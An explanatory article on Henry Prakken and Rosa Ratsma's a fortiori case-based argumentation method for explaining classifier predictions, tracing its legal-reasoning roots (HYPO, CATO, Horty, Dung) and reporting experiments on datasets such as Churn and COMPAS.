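# Henry Prakken's argumentation-based approach to explainable AI

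## Arguing from past cases, and how it came to be applied to machine learning

Henry Prakken's approach to explainable AI is to defend a machine-learning model's output the way a lawyer defends a decision, by citing a similar case that had the same outcome and then answering objections to the comparison. Explainable AI is the field that looks for ways to give people reasons for such outputs. Prakken developed the method with Rosa Ratsma, then a student at Utrecht University, and later researchers call it AF-CBA, for "a fortiori case-based argumentation". It covers decisions with two possible outcomes, such as whether to grant a loan or hire an applicant.

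According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Prakken took degrees in law and philosophy, then wrote a doctoral thesis on logical tools for modelling legal argument, and has been professor of AI and law at Utrecht since September 2023. In his inaugural address, *Can computers argue like a lawyer?* (2024), he said he had "always done knowledge-based AI, using logic". In that kind of AI, people write the knowledge and reasoning rules into the program themselves.

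A machine learning classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, learns from labelled examples. Its knowledge is spread over statistical relationships that even specialists often cannot follow. A bank clerk may see that the model has refused a loan but have no way to check whether the refusal makes sense. The model is a black box to the people who use it, either because it is a trade secret or because looking inside does not help them understand it.

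In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma (2022) designed their method for both situations. It is model-agnostic, meaning that it uses the model's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. It also requires the training data and information about which outcome each input feature favours.

The method relies on an analogy between training data and a court's case law, since both are collections of situations with known outcomes. Each training example can therefore be treated as a decided case, and the whole set as a case base. The focus case is the new input whose predicted outcome someone wants explained. A precedent is a past case that one side cites in an argument. In ordinary legal use, the outcome of the new case is still to be determined, but here the classifier has already supplied it, and the task is to see whether past cases support it.

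The analogy is loose, since common-law courts must follow precedent but a classifier need not follow its training examples. Prakken and Ratsma also grant that they do not know how the people who decided those examples reasoned. They justify an outcome by giving the assumptions under which one can defend it, and leave open how the model reached it.

### HYPO and CATO

The legal half of the analogy dates from the 1980s, when Edwina Rissland and her doctoral student Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that generated arguments about US trade secrets law. In a trade secrets dispute, a plaintiff alleges that a defendant has misused confidential business information. No clear rule settles these disputes, so courts weigh the circumstances that favor each side. Trevor Bench-Capon, who worked on legal argument at Liverpool, called HYPO "without doubt the most influential AI and Law project".

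HYPO's arguments have three steps. *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, a survey by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, including Prakken, illustrates them with a 1979 case, USM v. Marson Fastener. First, the defendant cites Automated Systems, a precedent in which the plaintiff had also disclosed the information to outsiders and in negotiations, and lost. Second, the plaintiff can reply in two ways. It can distinguish the precedent by pointing to a difference that matters, here that the plaintiff in the new case took security measures and the one in Automated Systems did not. It can also cite a counterexample, a precedent with the opposite outcome, here Space Aero. Third, the defendant distinguishes Space Aero. HYPO presents the best points for each side and leaves the user to decide which side should win.

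To compare cases, a program needs a common vocabulary, which factors provide. A factor is a feature that is either present or absent and that favours one of the two outcomes. For example, it favours the plaintiff if the defendant bribed an employee, and the defendant if anyone could reverse-engineer the product. The conditions of a legal rule ordinarily suffice for its conclusion, whereas a factor only adds weight to one side.

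A dimension is a feature with several ordered values, each more or less favourable to an outcome, such as the number of outsiders who learned the secret. A factor's tendency is the outcome it favours, and a dimension's tendency is the outcome its higher values favour. A dimension's tendency only compares values. Ten disclosures are worse for the plaintiff than five, but nobody has to decide whether five disclosures on their own favour one side or the other.

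Vincent Aleven and Ashley followed HYPO with CATO, which taught law students to distinguish cases well. CATO used only factors and arranged them in a hierarchy, with concrete factors at the bottom and the more abstract legal concerns they bear on above them. The hierarchy allowed a new kind of reply, which was to downplay a distinction. Suppose the precedent involved an agreement not to compete and the new case does not. The side relying on the precedent can answer that the defendant in the new case knew the information was confidential, and that this substitutes for the missing agreement. Or it can answer that the agreement in the precedent was not specific, and that this weakness cancelled the advantage of having one. Prakken and Ratsma later based their own replies on these two patterns, substitution and cancellation.

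### When a precedent settles a new case

HYPO and CATO produce good debates, but neither deals much with whether past cases can ever force a judge's decision. Around 2004, the philosopher John Horty and, independently, Bram Roth identified a principle for this. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom 2025), a Utrecht thesis that Prakken co-supervised, illustrates it with bail. In the example, a judge released a defendant who had strong ties to the community and posed no risk of reoffending, but who had no record of turning up for trial. If the next defendant differs only in having such a record, the judge should grant bail a fortiori, meaning "all the more".

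Horty's "result model" makes the principle exact. Take a precedent P with a certain outcome. Write P⁺ for the set of its factors that favour that outcome and P⁻ for the set of those that go against it. Do the same for the new case F, sorting its factors by that same outcome. The outcome is forced in the new case if the case base contains a precedent with that outcome for which

P⁺ ⊆ F⁺ and F⁻ ⊆ P⁻,

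where ⊆ means "is contained in". The new case must have at least the precedent's favourable factors and at most its unfavourable ones. No weights come into it. The precedent has shown that one set of reasons was enough to beat another, and the new case can only widen the margin.

Prakken and Ratsma use a small trade-secrets dispute as their running example, with six factors, two precedents and a new case.

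| Factor | Favours | Precedent 1 (plaintiff won) | Precedent 2 (defendant won) | New case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant deceived the plaintiff | plaintiff | yes | no | no |
| Defendant bribed an employee | plaintiff | no | yes | yes |
| Plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff | yes | no | yes |
| Information obtainable elsewhere | defendant | yes | yes | no |
| Product reverse-engineerable | defendant | no | no | yes |
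| Plaintiff disclosed the secret | defendant | yes | yes | yes |

Neither precedent forces an outcome in the new case. Precedent 1 would force a win for the plaintiff only if the new case had both deception and security measures, and if nothing favored the defendant beyond availability elsewhere and disclosure. But the new case has no deception, and the product is reverse-engineerable, which favors the defendant. Precedent 2 does not force a win for the defendant, because the information was obtainable elsewhere in that case but is not in the new one, and because the new plaintiff took security measures while the earlier plaintiff had not.

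Each of these four obstacles is a relevant difference, meaning a difference that stops a precedent from settling the focus case. Other differences do not prevent this. If the new case had involved deception, bribery, security measures and disclosure, precedent 1 would have forced a win for the plaintiff, and the extra bribery would only have strengthened the plaintiff's side.

The principle also gives a test of whether the case base is consistent. A case base is inconsistent if one case is at least as strong for an outcome as another case that received that outcome, but was decided the other way. The two precedents above are consistent. Adding a third case with bribery, availability elsewhere, disclosure and reverse-engineering would make the case base inconsistent if the plaintiff won, because the defendant won precedent 2 with fewer points in its favour and the same single point against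 it. The principle would then require both outcomes in some new cases. Courts try to avoid such conflicts, but training data often contain them.

The test has the same form with dimensions. An outcome is forced if some precedent had it and the new case is at least as favourable to it on every dimension. Suppose the plaintiff in precedent 1 restricted entry by visitors and told 20 outsiders, while the plaintiff in the new case only controlled access to the premises and told 10. HYPO's scale ranks access control as the weaker measure, so the new plaintiff is worse off on security. That difference disappears if we record only whether there were any measures at all. The new plaintiff is better off on disclosure, having told fewer outsiders.

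This simplicity limits what the model can represent. Each dimension must run in one direction, so the model cannot capture that both low and high blood pressure point to disease while a normal value does not. It also treats features as independent, so a factor cannot favour one side only when some other factor is present. Bench-Capon and colleagues recall that Prakken himself had published a counterexample to the idea that reasons for the same side always add up. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but the two together may be pleasant enough to be a reason to go. The usual answer is to describe the domain with better-chosen factors. A lawyer drawing up a list of factors by hand can do this, but it is much harder for someone given the input columns of an existing classifier. Prakken and Ratsma accept that their method may therefore be less suited to non-linear models, in which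 the effect of one feature can depend on another.

Later work has tried to remove other simplifications. The result model goes from factors to outcome in one step, without the intermediate concepts that CATO had, and it assumes that every factor is known to be present or absent. *Hierarchical models of precedential constraint*, by van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, extends the representation of cases, partly to help interpret data-driven systems. Bench-Capon criticised such hierarchical models, and Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) replied in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*.

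### Which arguments survive

In the running example, Horty's test is negative for both sides, and lawyers would start arguing at that point. Judging their exchange requires a theory of which arguments hold up once all the attacks are considered. Dung (1995) provided one in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. The theory ignores what the arguments are about and represents a dispute as a graph, in which the points are arguments and an arrow from one to another means that the first attacks the second.

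Dung's own example has three arguments. Two people, A and B, whose countries are at war, dispute who is to blame for the lack of negotiations. A blames B's government because it does not recognise A's (argument 1). B answers that A's government does not recognise B's either (argument 2). A replies that B's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it (argument 3). Arguments 1 and 2 attack each other, argument 3 attacks argument 2, and nothing attacks argument 3.

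The grounded extension is the most cautious set of arguments that a reasonable person should accept, and one can build it in rounds. In the first round, one accepts every argument that has no attackers, which here is only argument 3. In each later round, one accepts every argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already accepted. Argument 1 is accepted in the second round because argument 3 attacks its only attacker, argument 2. A third round adds nothing, so the grounded extension consists of arguments 1 and 3. Without argument 3, arguments 1 and 2 would only attack each other, and the grounded extension would be empty.

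Argument 3 is accepted because nobody answered it. Whether the government really is a terrorist one does not affect the calculation. An argument's status depends entirely on which counterarguments are in the graph, so whoever decides what can count as an attack or a reply strongly influences the result.

In 1996, Prakken and Giovanni Sartor were among the first to use Dung's theory in AI and law. They also recast proof as a dialogue in which an argument is justified if its proponent has a winning strategy, meaning a plan of replies that answers every possible attack.

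### From a workshop paper to the 2022 article

Čyras and colleagues had already used Dung's graphs to explain outcomes from past cases, and Prakken took from them the idea of presenting an explanation as a winning strategy. But their features were only present or absent, with no tendency to favour one outcome or the other. Prakken and Ratsma illustrate the problem with a focus case that has one factor for its outcome and one against, and a past case with the same outcome that has both of these factors and a further one against. The past case is the ideal precedent because it reached that outcome despite the extra opposing factor. Without tendencies, the method of Čyras and colleagues treats the extra factor only as a feature that the focus case lacks, and so leaves the precedent out of the explanation.

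Prakken (2020), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, a workshop paper with the same main title as the later article, combined Horty's test, factors and dimensions that have tendencies, and a dispute over precedents that is decided using Dung's theory. The paper was purely formal. Ratsma (2020), in *Unboxing the Black Box using Case-Based Argumentation*, a master's thesis supervised by Prakken, put the proposal into practice and, based on the results, suggested a new argumentation framework. Ratsma also asked whether such a system might replace or monitor a black-box model, and ran a small experiment with users.

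The joint article appeared in the journal *Argument & Computation* in June 2022. Prakken and Ratsma kept the workshop paper's trade-secrets example almost unchanged, but replaced a product that was "not unique" with information that was "obtainable elsewhere". They also added experiments on three data sets.

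## How the model turns a prediction into a dispute between two sides

Prakken and Ratsma's model takes a classifier's prediction as given and has a proponent defend it against an opponent, using the training data and the features' tendencies. Domain experts can supply the tendencies, or a program can estimate them from correlations in the data. From the result, the user can see whether past cases force the predicted outcome and, if not, what one would have to accept for them to force it. The proponent and opponent are only roles in a calculation, and one program can play both.

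### Choosing a precedent

The proponent opens by citing a past case that had the predicted outcome, and wants one with as few relevant differences as possible. To find them, sort the factors of both cases by the precedent's outcome, as in Horty's test. The relevant differences between a precedent P and the focus case F are then

D(P, F) = (P⁺ \ F⁺) ∪ (F⁻ \ P⁻),

where "\\" means "without" and "∪" joins two sets. In words, they are the favourable factors that the precedent had and the focus case lacks, plus the unfavourable factors that the focus case has and the precedent lacked. If there are none, the precedent forces its outcome.

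The same formula applies to a precedent with the opposite outcome, but the differences then help the other side. If a classifier predicts that the plaintiff wins the trade-secrets dispute, the two differences from precedent 1 weaken the proponent's argument, while the two from precedent 2 are reasons not to follow that precedent.

The proponent can only cite a precedent that had the predicted outcome and shares with the focus case at least one factor favouring that outcome. It must also be a best precedent, meaning that no other case with that outcome has a strictly smaller set of relevant differences. For example, a classifier might approve a loan applicant who has a steady job and some debts. One past applicant got a loan with a steady job, savings and debts, and another with a steady job, savings and no debts. The first is the better precedent because it differs from the focus case only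 in savings, while the second also differs in debts.

This rule leaves many ties. A precedent with one relevant difference does not beat a precedent with ten unless that one difference is among the ten. *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* (2022), by van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues including Prakken, proposes counting the differences instead. Its rule first selects the precedents with the fewest features on which the focus case is worse, then keeps those that match the focus case exactly on the most features. On Prakken and Ratsma's three data sets, this cut the average number of best precedents from about 82, 77 and 106 to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6. The paper calls the rule "somewhat ad-hoc". The rule also gives every feature the same importance, which a lawyer would not do.

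### The moves

The opponent can distinguish the cited precedent by pointing out that the focus case lacks one or more of the precedent's favourable factors, or has unfavourable factors that the precedent lacks. The opponent can also cite a counterexample, a precedent with the opposite outcome. The rules exclude a counterexample only if it has relevant differences from the focus case and the proponent's precedent has none.

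The proponent answers a distinction with a downplaying move, which can work by substitution or by cancellation. In the trade-secrets dispute, the choices are these:

| Opponent's distinction | Reply by substitution | Reply by cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| The new case has no deception | Bribery takes its place, since both are questionable ways to get a secret | The information is no longer obtainable elsewhere, so the defendant has lost a point too |
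| The product is reverse-engineerable | This takes the place of "obtainable elsewhere", since either way outsiders could get the information | Bribery is a new point for the plaintiff and outweighs it |

If a distinction involves several factors, the proponent can combine the two kinds of reply, for example by finding a substitute for one missing factor and cancelling the loss of another.

The proponent must answer a counterexample with a move that attacks it and that it cannot attack in return. The original precedent cannot serve as this move if both it and the counterexample have relevant differences, because the two then attack each other. So the proponent uses a transformed precedent, which is the original altered until it has no relevant differences left. The proponent uses downplaying moves to argue that these alterations make no difference to the outcome.

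A player who cannot move loses. The explanation is a winning strategy for the proponent, so it also includes replies to attacks that a particular user might never think of.

### The trade-secrets dispute from start to finish

The proponent cites precedent 1. The opponent objects that the defendant in that case deceived the plaintiff, while the new defendant did not. The proponent replies that the new defendant bribed an employee, which is a similar kind of wrong. The opponent also objects that the new product can be reverse-engineered. The proponent replies that outsiders had much the same access in precedent 1, because the information was available elsewhere, and that the plaintiff won anyway.

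Each reply changes precedent 1:

| Version of precedent 1 | For the plaintiff | For the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| As decided | deception, security measures | obtainable elsewhere, disclosure |
| Bribery replaces deception | bribery, security measures | obtainable elsewhere, disclosure |
| "Reverse-engineerable" replaces "obtainable elsewhere" | bribery, security measures | reverse-engineerable, disclosure |

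The last version has exactly the same factors as the new case. If a court had actually decided such a case for the plaintiff, that precedent would force a decision for the plaintiff in the new case.

The opponent can still cite precedent 2, in which the defendant won despite bribing an employee. The proponent answers with the transformed version of precedent 1. Precedent 2 has two relevant differences from the new case and the transformed precedent has none. Precedent 2 therefore cannot attack the transformed precedent, and the opponent has no moves left.

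This exchange shows the user that the prediction is defensible if bribery supports the plaintiff as strongly as deception did, and if reverse-engineering helps the defendant no more than availability elsewhere did. A user who thinks reverse-engineering is a much stronger defence than availability elsewhere has a specific reason to doubt the prediction.

The proponent could also have used the two cancelling replies. They lead to the same transformed precedent but rest on different assumptions, namely that the lack of another source makes up for the lack of deception and that bribery outweighs reverse-engineering. Prakken and Ratsma define both versions as explanations and do not rank them.

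### The version for dimensions

With dimensions, the opponent has one distinguishing move, Worse, for listing every dimension on which the focus case is less favourable to the predicted outcome than the precedent. The proponent has one downplaying move, Compensates, for claiming that some of the dimensions on which the focus case is more favourable make up for those listed.

Prakken and Ratsma repeat the trade-secrets dispute with four levels of security, from weakest to strongest: minimal measures, controlled access to the premises, restricted entry for visitors, and restricted entry for employees. The new plaintiff is again one level below the plaintiff in precedent 1, but told 10 outsiders instead of 20. The plaintiff in precedent 2 took minimal measures and told 5.

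When the proponent cites precedent 1, the opponent's Worse move lists the lack of deception, the weaker security and the fact that the product can be reverse-engineered. The proponent can reply that bribery, the smaller number of disclosures, or both make up for these. Prakken and Ratsma mention only those two, but under their definition the proponent could also point out that the information is not obtainable elsewhere. The model builds the transformed precedent by copying the focus case's values into precedent 1 for all the features named in the two moves, a method Prakken and Ratsma admit is "rather crude".

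The Compensates move is also less informative to the user because it does not show whether bribery replaces deception or outweighs something else. Prakken's 2020 workshop paper had kept factors separate from dimensions because the absence of a factor can be neutral. For example, bribing an employee helps the plaintiff's claim, but not bribing one need not count against it. This separation prevented a factor from compensating for a worse value on a dimension, so the 2022 article dropped it and treated each factor as a dimension with the values 0 and 1.

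In one of the article's sample explanations, a classifier predicts that a telephone customer will stay with the company. Compared with the cited precedent, this customer has been a member for three fewer months and has paid $21 less in total, which makes staying less likely. In favour of staying, the customer is male, shares the membership with a partner, pays $7 less per month and pays by automatic bank transfer. According to the explanation, past cases force "stay" if the factors in favour of staying compensate for those against it. A manager could probably judge whether a cheaper plan makes up for three fewer months of membership, but it is harder to see why being male should, and the explanation gives no reason.

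### Why the proponent can always win

Prakken and Ratsma call their model "top-level" because it does not define which features can make up for others, or why. Someone has to add those definitions, perhaps from legal knowledge about the field. Until then, the model includes no justification for a statement such as "bribery replaces deception".

The article proves that the proponent can win from any best precedent, if there is a precedent to cite and the definitions supply at least one reply to every distinction. The opponent has no move against a downplaying reply, so the dispute over each distinction ends there. Together, the replies turn the precedent into one without relevant differences, which answers every counterexample. No line of the dispute is therefore longer than three moves. A real opponent would probably go on to argue that bribery and deception are not alike, but the rules include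 no such move.

The proponent may also answer a distinction with an empty reply, saying that the difference does not matter but citing no advantage to offset it. In the loan example, this is the only reply available because the new applicant lacks the savings of the best precedent and has no extra advantage over it.

How much a win means depends on what the past cases force:

- **They force the predicted outcome.** The proponent cites a precedent without relevant differences, and the opponent cannot distinguish it. If an inconsistent case base forces the other outcome as well, the opponent can cite an equally strong counterexample. The proponent then answers with the original precedent, which needs no changes.
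- **They force neither outcome.** This is the situation in the trade-secrets dispute. The downplaying moves show what one must accept for the precedent to force the prediction.
- **They force only the opposite outcome.** The proponent still wins, but anyone who accepts the transformed precedent as a real one makes the case base inconsistent.

The defence in the last situation can be weak. Suppose there is another precedent, which the plaintiff won with bribery in the plaintiff's favour and disclosure against. A classifier then predicts a win for the plaintiff in a dispute with bribery, disclosure, availability elsewhere and reverse-engineering. Precedent 2 forces a win for the defendant, who won that case with fewer factors in their favour. The proponent can cite the added precedent, but has to say that availability elsewhere and reverse-engineering do not matter, even though the dispute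 has no further factor in the plaintiff's favour to offset them. Without the added precedent there would be no defence, because precedent 1 has no factor in the plaintiff's favour in common with this dispute.

The method can defend almost any prediction, so one could object that it cannot tell good predictions from bad ones. Prakken and Ratsma answer that they did not design it as a second classifier to compete with the first. The proponent's win matters less than the assumptions it requires, and the user decides whether to accept them. This is a fair answer when a lawyer can discuss the assumptions, as with those about bribery and deception. It is weaker when the reply is empty or the list of compensating features is long. In any case, the user has to read the moves, because the user learns almost nothing from the win alone.

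### What can compensate for what

Van Woerkom and colleagues proved that the proponent has a winning strategy from a given precedent if and only if the precedent forces the outcome or the features on which the focus case is better compensate for those on which it is worse. In either situation, they say that the precedent "justifies" the outcome. One can therefore describe the model without a game, as a search for a best precedent that justifies the prediction. The dispute presents the result, which the rules of compensation determine. They point out that the 2022 article allowed every compensation in both its running example and its experiments.

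They then ask what sensible rules would look like, using predictions that a convict is at high risk of reoffending. In their example, youth and earlier offences both point to high risk. A rule might say that four or more earlier offences make up for anything else. They suggest three general requirements:

- If some features compensate for a weakness, they still do so when further favourable features join them.
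- If some features compensate for several weaknesses together, they also compensate for any part of them.
- If one set of features compensates for one group of weaknesses and another set for another group, the two sets together compensate for both groups.

The last requirement is open to doubt because it doesn't require the two sets to be different. Suppose that having told only 10 outsiders would make up for weaker security alone, or for the lack of deception alone. The requirement then lets this one advantage make up for both at once, though few judges would count it twice.

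Prakken and Ratsma's definition of compensation also has a problem, because it takes into account the focus case's values but not the precedent's. Suppose the age is 45 in the precedent and 50 in the focus case. Someone might reasonably treat five years as too little to matter. But a rule that lets the focus case's other features make up for an age of 50 would also apply if the age in the precedent were 20. Van Woerkom and colleagues solve this by defining justification between whole cases, so that a rule can take the size of the gap into account. They warn that if the rules do not match the classifier's real reasons, the justification is likely to become "a rationalization".

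### The alternative without tendencies

Čyras and colleagues' method, AA-CBR (not to be confused with AF-CBA), also uses past cases as arguments, but it computes the outcome itself. In *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation* (2016), Čyras, Satoh and Toni illustrate it with Bob, who wants to know whether £800 to £900 a month is a reasonable rent for a spare room. The room is small, with its own bathroom, in an open-plan flat in a building with a gym.

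The method starts from a default answer, here "yes", meaning that the room will rent within the price range. A past case attacks cases that have the opposite outcome and only some of its features. A small room that rented outside the range attacks the default. A small room with its own bathroom that rented within the range attacks that case, so the default stands, and this chain of cases is the explanation. If a third small room, with its own bathroom but in an open-plan flat, rented outside the range, it attacks the second case and the answer becomes "no".

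In Prakken and Ratsma's model, that last case could make the case base inconsistent. If a private bathroom and an open-plan flat both favour "yes", a room with both should do at least as well as a room with one. In AA-CBR, two cases conflict only when they have exactly the same features and different outcomes. Prakken and Ratsma consider this a weakness, since it hides conflicts that a user may want to know about. For Bob it may be a strength, because "yes" stands for a price band, and a room with both advantages might rent for more than £900. A model in which each feature always favours the same outcome cannot represent that.

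AA-CBR discards past cases with features that the new case lacks. In the trade-secrets dispute, where the information was obtainable elsewhere, it discards both precedents and returns whichever outcome someone chose as the default. Prakken and Ratsma's model uses both precedents and gives reasons for preferring one, but they note that this advantage depends on knowing which outcome each feature favours.

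*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) has a credit-card example that shows the difference again. A bank rejected one applicant who had a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited history and too little income but a long, stable employment record. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. AA-CBR rejects the application under either default. Horty's test forces neither outcome, because the new applicant has a favourable factor that the rejected applicant did not have, the good relationship, but lacks the approved applicant's employment record.

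Later versions of AA-CBR have removed some of its restrictions. Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning*, let users state which features matter more. Gould and Toni (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, trained a version that learns the importance of features and cases from data. It can handle features that are not simply present or absent, and more than two outcomes. Its learned weights determine how strongly cases attack or support each other, and nobody has to state in advance which outcome a feature favours.

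Prakken and Ratsma's model allows features to have many values but allows only two outcomes, since every argument supports one outcome and opposes the other. Its fixed tendencies also affect which replies the proponent can use. If purple mushrooms are more often edible, but only because large purple ones are, the proponent can still cite the purple colour of a small mushroom to make up for a sign that it is poisonous.

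## What tests on data and with people have shown

The proponent can almost always win, so a user needs to know whether past cases force a prediction outright or only with extra assumptions. Prakken and Ratsma measured how often each happens on three public data sets. Mushroom classifies mushroom samples as edible or poisonous, Churn covers customers who stayed with or left a telephone company, and Admission covers applicants to a master's programme.

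A program set the tendencies from the correlation between each feature and the outcome. For features with categories, such as colour, it correlated each category separately and ranked the categories. It then explained each case, using all the others as possible precedents.

| | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Consistent cases | 98.8% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
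| Trivial explanations | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Average number of best precedents | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| The same, for non-trivial explanations only | 9 | 19 | 6 |

A case counts as consistent here if no other case forces the opposite outcome. An explanation is trivial if it cites a precedent that has no relevant differences from the case being explained.

A lawyer would welcome such a precedent, but it leaves most of the model unused, because there is no need to argue that some differences between cases make up for others. Trivial explanations like this are more common with larger case bases. With random samples of 500 cases, they made up only 77.0% of explanations on the Mushroom dataset and 62.2% on Churn.

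In the Churn data, past customers also force the wrong outcome for 51.6% of customers. In these cases, the opponent can answer the proponent's precedent with an equally good one, and the proponent's reply doesn't help a manager choose between them. A fairly small group of exceptional customers causes these conflicts, since removing 798 of them (11.3%) makes the case base consistent.

The number of best precedents matters because the user normally sees one explanation. If 80 other precedents would have served equally well, the choice is close to arbitrary.

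Prakken and Ratsma were encouraged that the proponent seldom had to reply that a difference simply does not matter. In the three samples of 500 cases each, only one case in total required this empty reply whichever best precedent the proponent cited. But the experiments allowed every compensation, so this result shows only that nearly every case was better than some best precedent in at least one respect.

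### Correct and incorrect predictions

These runs used the true outcomes in place of predictions. Prakken and Ratsma also trained six classifiers and used the method to justify the output of the best one, including its mistakes. They left out the Mushroom dataset, on which several classifiers made no mistakes.

On the Admission dataset, 95.1% of correct predictions and 68.8% of incorrect ones had a trivial explanation, in which a precedent forces the prediction. If 4 in 100 predictions are wrong, roughly the rate implied by the classifier's score, a user who sees that no precedent forces a prediction should raise their estimate of the chance of error from 4% to about 21%. The lack of such a precedent is a useful warning, but most of the predictions it flags are still correct, and more than two thirds of the mistakes have a precedent that seems to justify them.

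The figures on the full Churn data were 96.9% and 93.5%. If 20% of the predictions are wrong, a trivial explanation lowers the chance of error only to about 19%, so a manager learns almost nothing from it.

Inconsistency was a better signal on Churn, where the best classifier scored 0.891 on consistent cases and 0.722 on inconsistent ones (1 is perfect). Prakken and Ratsma therefore suggest telling users when past cases conflict, and showing them cases with the opposite outcome even if the rules of the dispute do not require it.

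### Which data suit the model

Prakken and Ratsma thought it natural for Churn to be inconsistent, because customers differ in what they want. A re-analysis suggests that the tendencies also contributed to the inconsistency. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning: From Theory to Data* (2024), van Woerkom, Prakken and two others replaced the correlations with logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the effects of all features together. They also removed duplicate cases. Consistency on Churn was 59.2% with correlations and 95.6% with logistic regression. On Admission it rose from 80.2% to 91.2%, and on Mushroom from 98.8% to 100%.

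Correlation works badly for rare categories because it stays close to zero whatever the category's effect. The COMPAS data describe people arrested in the United States and whether they reoffended within two years. In the original records, 0.4% were Asian and 34% were white. The Asian group reoffended less often than the white group (28% compared with 40%), but correlation ranked the white group as the least likely to reoffend.

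Logistic regression made the Churn data more consistent, but it also left most customers without a precedent that forced their outcome. Of the 7,010 remaining customers, 1,259 had no such precedent with correlations, compared with 6,009 with logistic regression. Most cases could no longer be ranked against each other, so they could neither conflict nor serve as precedents for one another. The high share of trivial explanations in 2022 therefore depended heavily on how the program chose the tendencies. With the tendencies from logistic regression, most explanations on Churn would need the downplaying moves, and their quality would depend on the rules for compensation.

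All three data sets from 2022 appear to be largely synthetic. The telephone company is fictional, for instance, and the mushroom samples are hypothetical. Van Woerkom and colleagues therefore used COMPAS, a real example of the sensitive decisions that people want explained. After preparation, it had 5,873 cases, of which only 8.1% were consistent.

Two people's cases caused much of the conflict in the data. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who had spent 70 days in jail on a felony charge and did not reoffend. By the a fortiori principle, nobody whose record gives less reason to expect reoffending should reoffend either. His case therefore forces the outcome "will not reoffend" for 4,036 people, but 1,765 of them did reoffend. The other was a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did reoffend. Her case forces "will reoffend" for thousands of people who did not.

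Van Woerkom and colleagues conclude that reoffending does not follow precedent, since one person's behaviour does not bind anyone else. They expected judgments of risk to follow it more closely. To test this, they kept only age and earlier offences and relabelled the cases with a simple risk rule, which made the data fully consistent. However, the rule guaranteed this result, because under it being younger or having more offences can only raise the predicted risk. The test therefore does not show that human decision-makers are as consistent.

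Legal rules can also break the model's assumptions without any error in the data. Van Woerkom and colleagues tested this with an invented welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital has to be nearby if the spouse is an in-patient and far away if the spouse is an out-patient, so greater distance does not always favour the same outcome. The pension age also depended on sex. Although a formula had labelled all 99,988 cases correctly, consistency was 71.1% with correlations and 48.5% with logistic regression. It rose to 100% after they removed distance, type of patient and sex and relabelled the cases. A data set built from Dutch tort law, whose features mostly fit the assumption, was 98.6% consistent from the start.

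### Repairs for conflicting or missing precedents

Removing exceptional cases makes a case base consistent, but then the explanation no longer reflects all the data. In *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) kept every case and scored each precedent for "authoritativeness", meaning how well the rest of the case base supports it.

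Of the cases at least as strong as a precedent for its outcome, let *a* be the number that received that outcome, counting the precedent itself, and *d* the number that received the opposite one. Let *N* be the size of the case base. The relative score is *a*/(*a* + *d*), and the absolute score is *a*/*N*. The relative score measures agreement, and the absolute score keeps a precedent with little support from scoring highly merely because no case contradicts it. In a case base of seven, a precedent with *a* = 3 and *d* = 0 has a relative score of 1 and an absolute score of 0.43. The version that worked best takes the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is 0.6 in this example.

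Peters and colleagues tried this on six data sets and counted how often the selected precedents forced conflicting outcomes. The total fell from 492,176 to 0 on COMPAS and from 333,584 to 0 on records of missed medical appointments. It fell from 62,600 to 16 on US Supreme Court cases and from 19,484 to 4 on Churn. The average number of best precedents rose from 29 to 44 on the Supreme Court data and from 34 to 43 on Churn, and hardly changed on COMPAS. (The starting figure for Churn is lower than the 77 of 2022, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable.)

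The published definition does not explain this drop. Under it, a precedent loses its place only to one that is at least as authoritative and has fewer relevant differences. A precedent that forces an outcome has no relevant differences, so it should always keep its place, whatever its score. The program presumably also used the scores in some other way.

Avoiding citations of conflicting precedents is also in tension with the 2022 advice to tell users about conflicts. It makes the explanation look cleaner, but the user may lose a sign that the classifier's output might be unreliable.

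The second repair deals with unavailable training data. Joeri Peters, who also works for the Netherlands National Police, and his co-authors had encountered cases where staff could use a classifier but couldn't see its training data because of privacy concerns. They instead build the case base from the classifier's earlier predictions.

They tested this on Churn by training a classifier on half the customers and adding the others to the case base one at a time, each with its predicted outcome. By the end, the number of best precedents and the share of trivial explanations were close to what they were with the true outcomes. There were fewer conflicts, probably because the classifier had given exceptional customers the outcome one would expect.

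Peters and colleagues see an advantage in this because the precedents now reflect what the classifier does, but such precedents provide no independent check on it. If a classifier wrongly rejects a whole group of applicants, its earlier rejections become the precedents used to justify the next one. Peters and colleagues admit that it is hard to say which kind of precedent is better for justifying a mistake, and they want users to know which kind they are seeing.

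### Tests with people

These measurements don't show whether people understand the explanations or make better decisions with them, and the 2022 article includes no tests with human users. Prakken and Ratsma looked at their own sample explanations and concluded that some had too many features, especially those for the Mushroom dataset, which has 22.

Ratsma ran a user experiment for the 2020 thesis. According to the thesis summary, the results "hint at the suitability of a monitor approach", in which case-based argumentation monitors a black-box model. This is weak support for one possible use and does not establish that users understand the disputes.

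Binns and colleagues (2018) studied case-based explanations other than Prakken's and found that this style may make a decision seem less just than other styles do. Prakken and Ratsma reply that the experiments did not test understanding, and that people might have judged the decisions more harshly because they understood them better.

If that is right, the finding would favour case-based explanations, at least for someone who wants people to notice bad decisions. But this is a conjecture, and it is just as possible that people dislike having their own application decided by what happened to a stranger, however well they understand the comparison.

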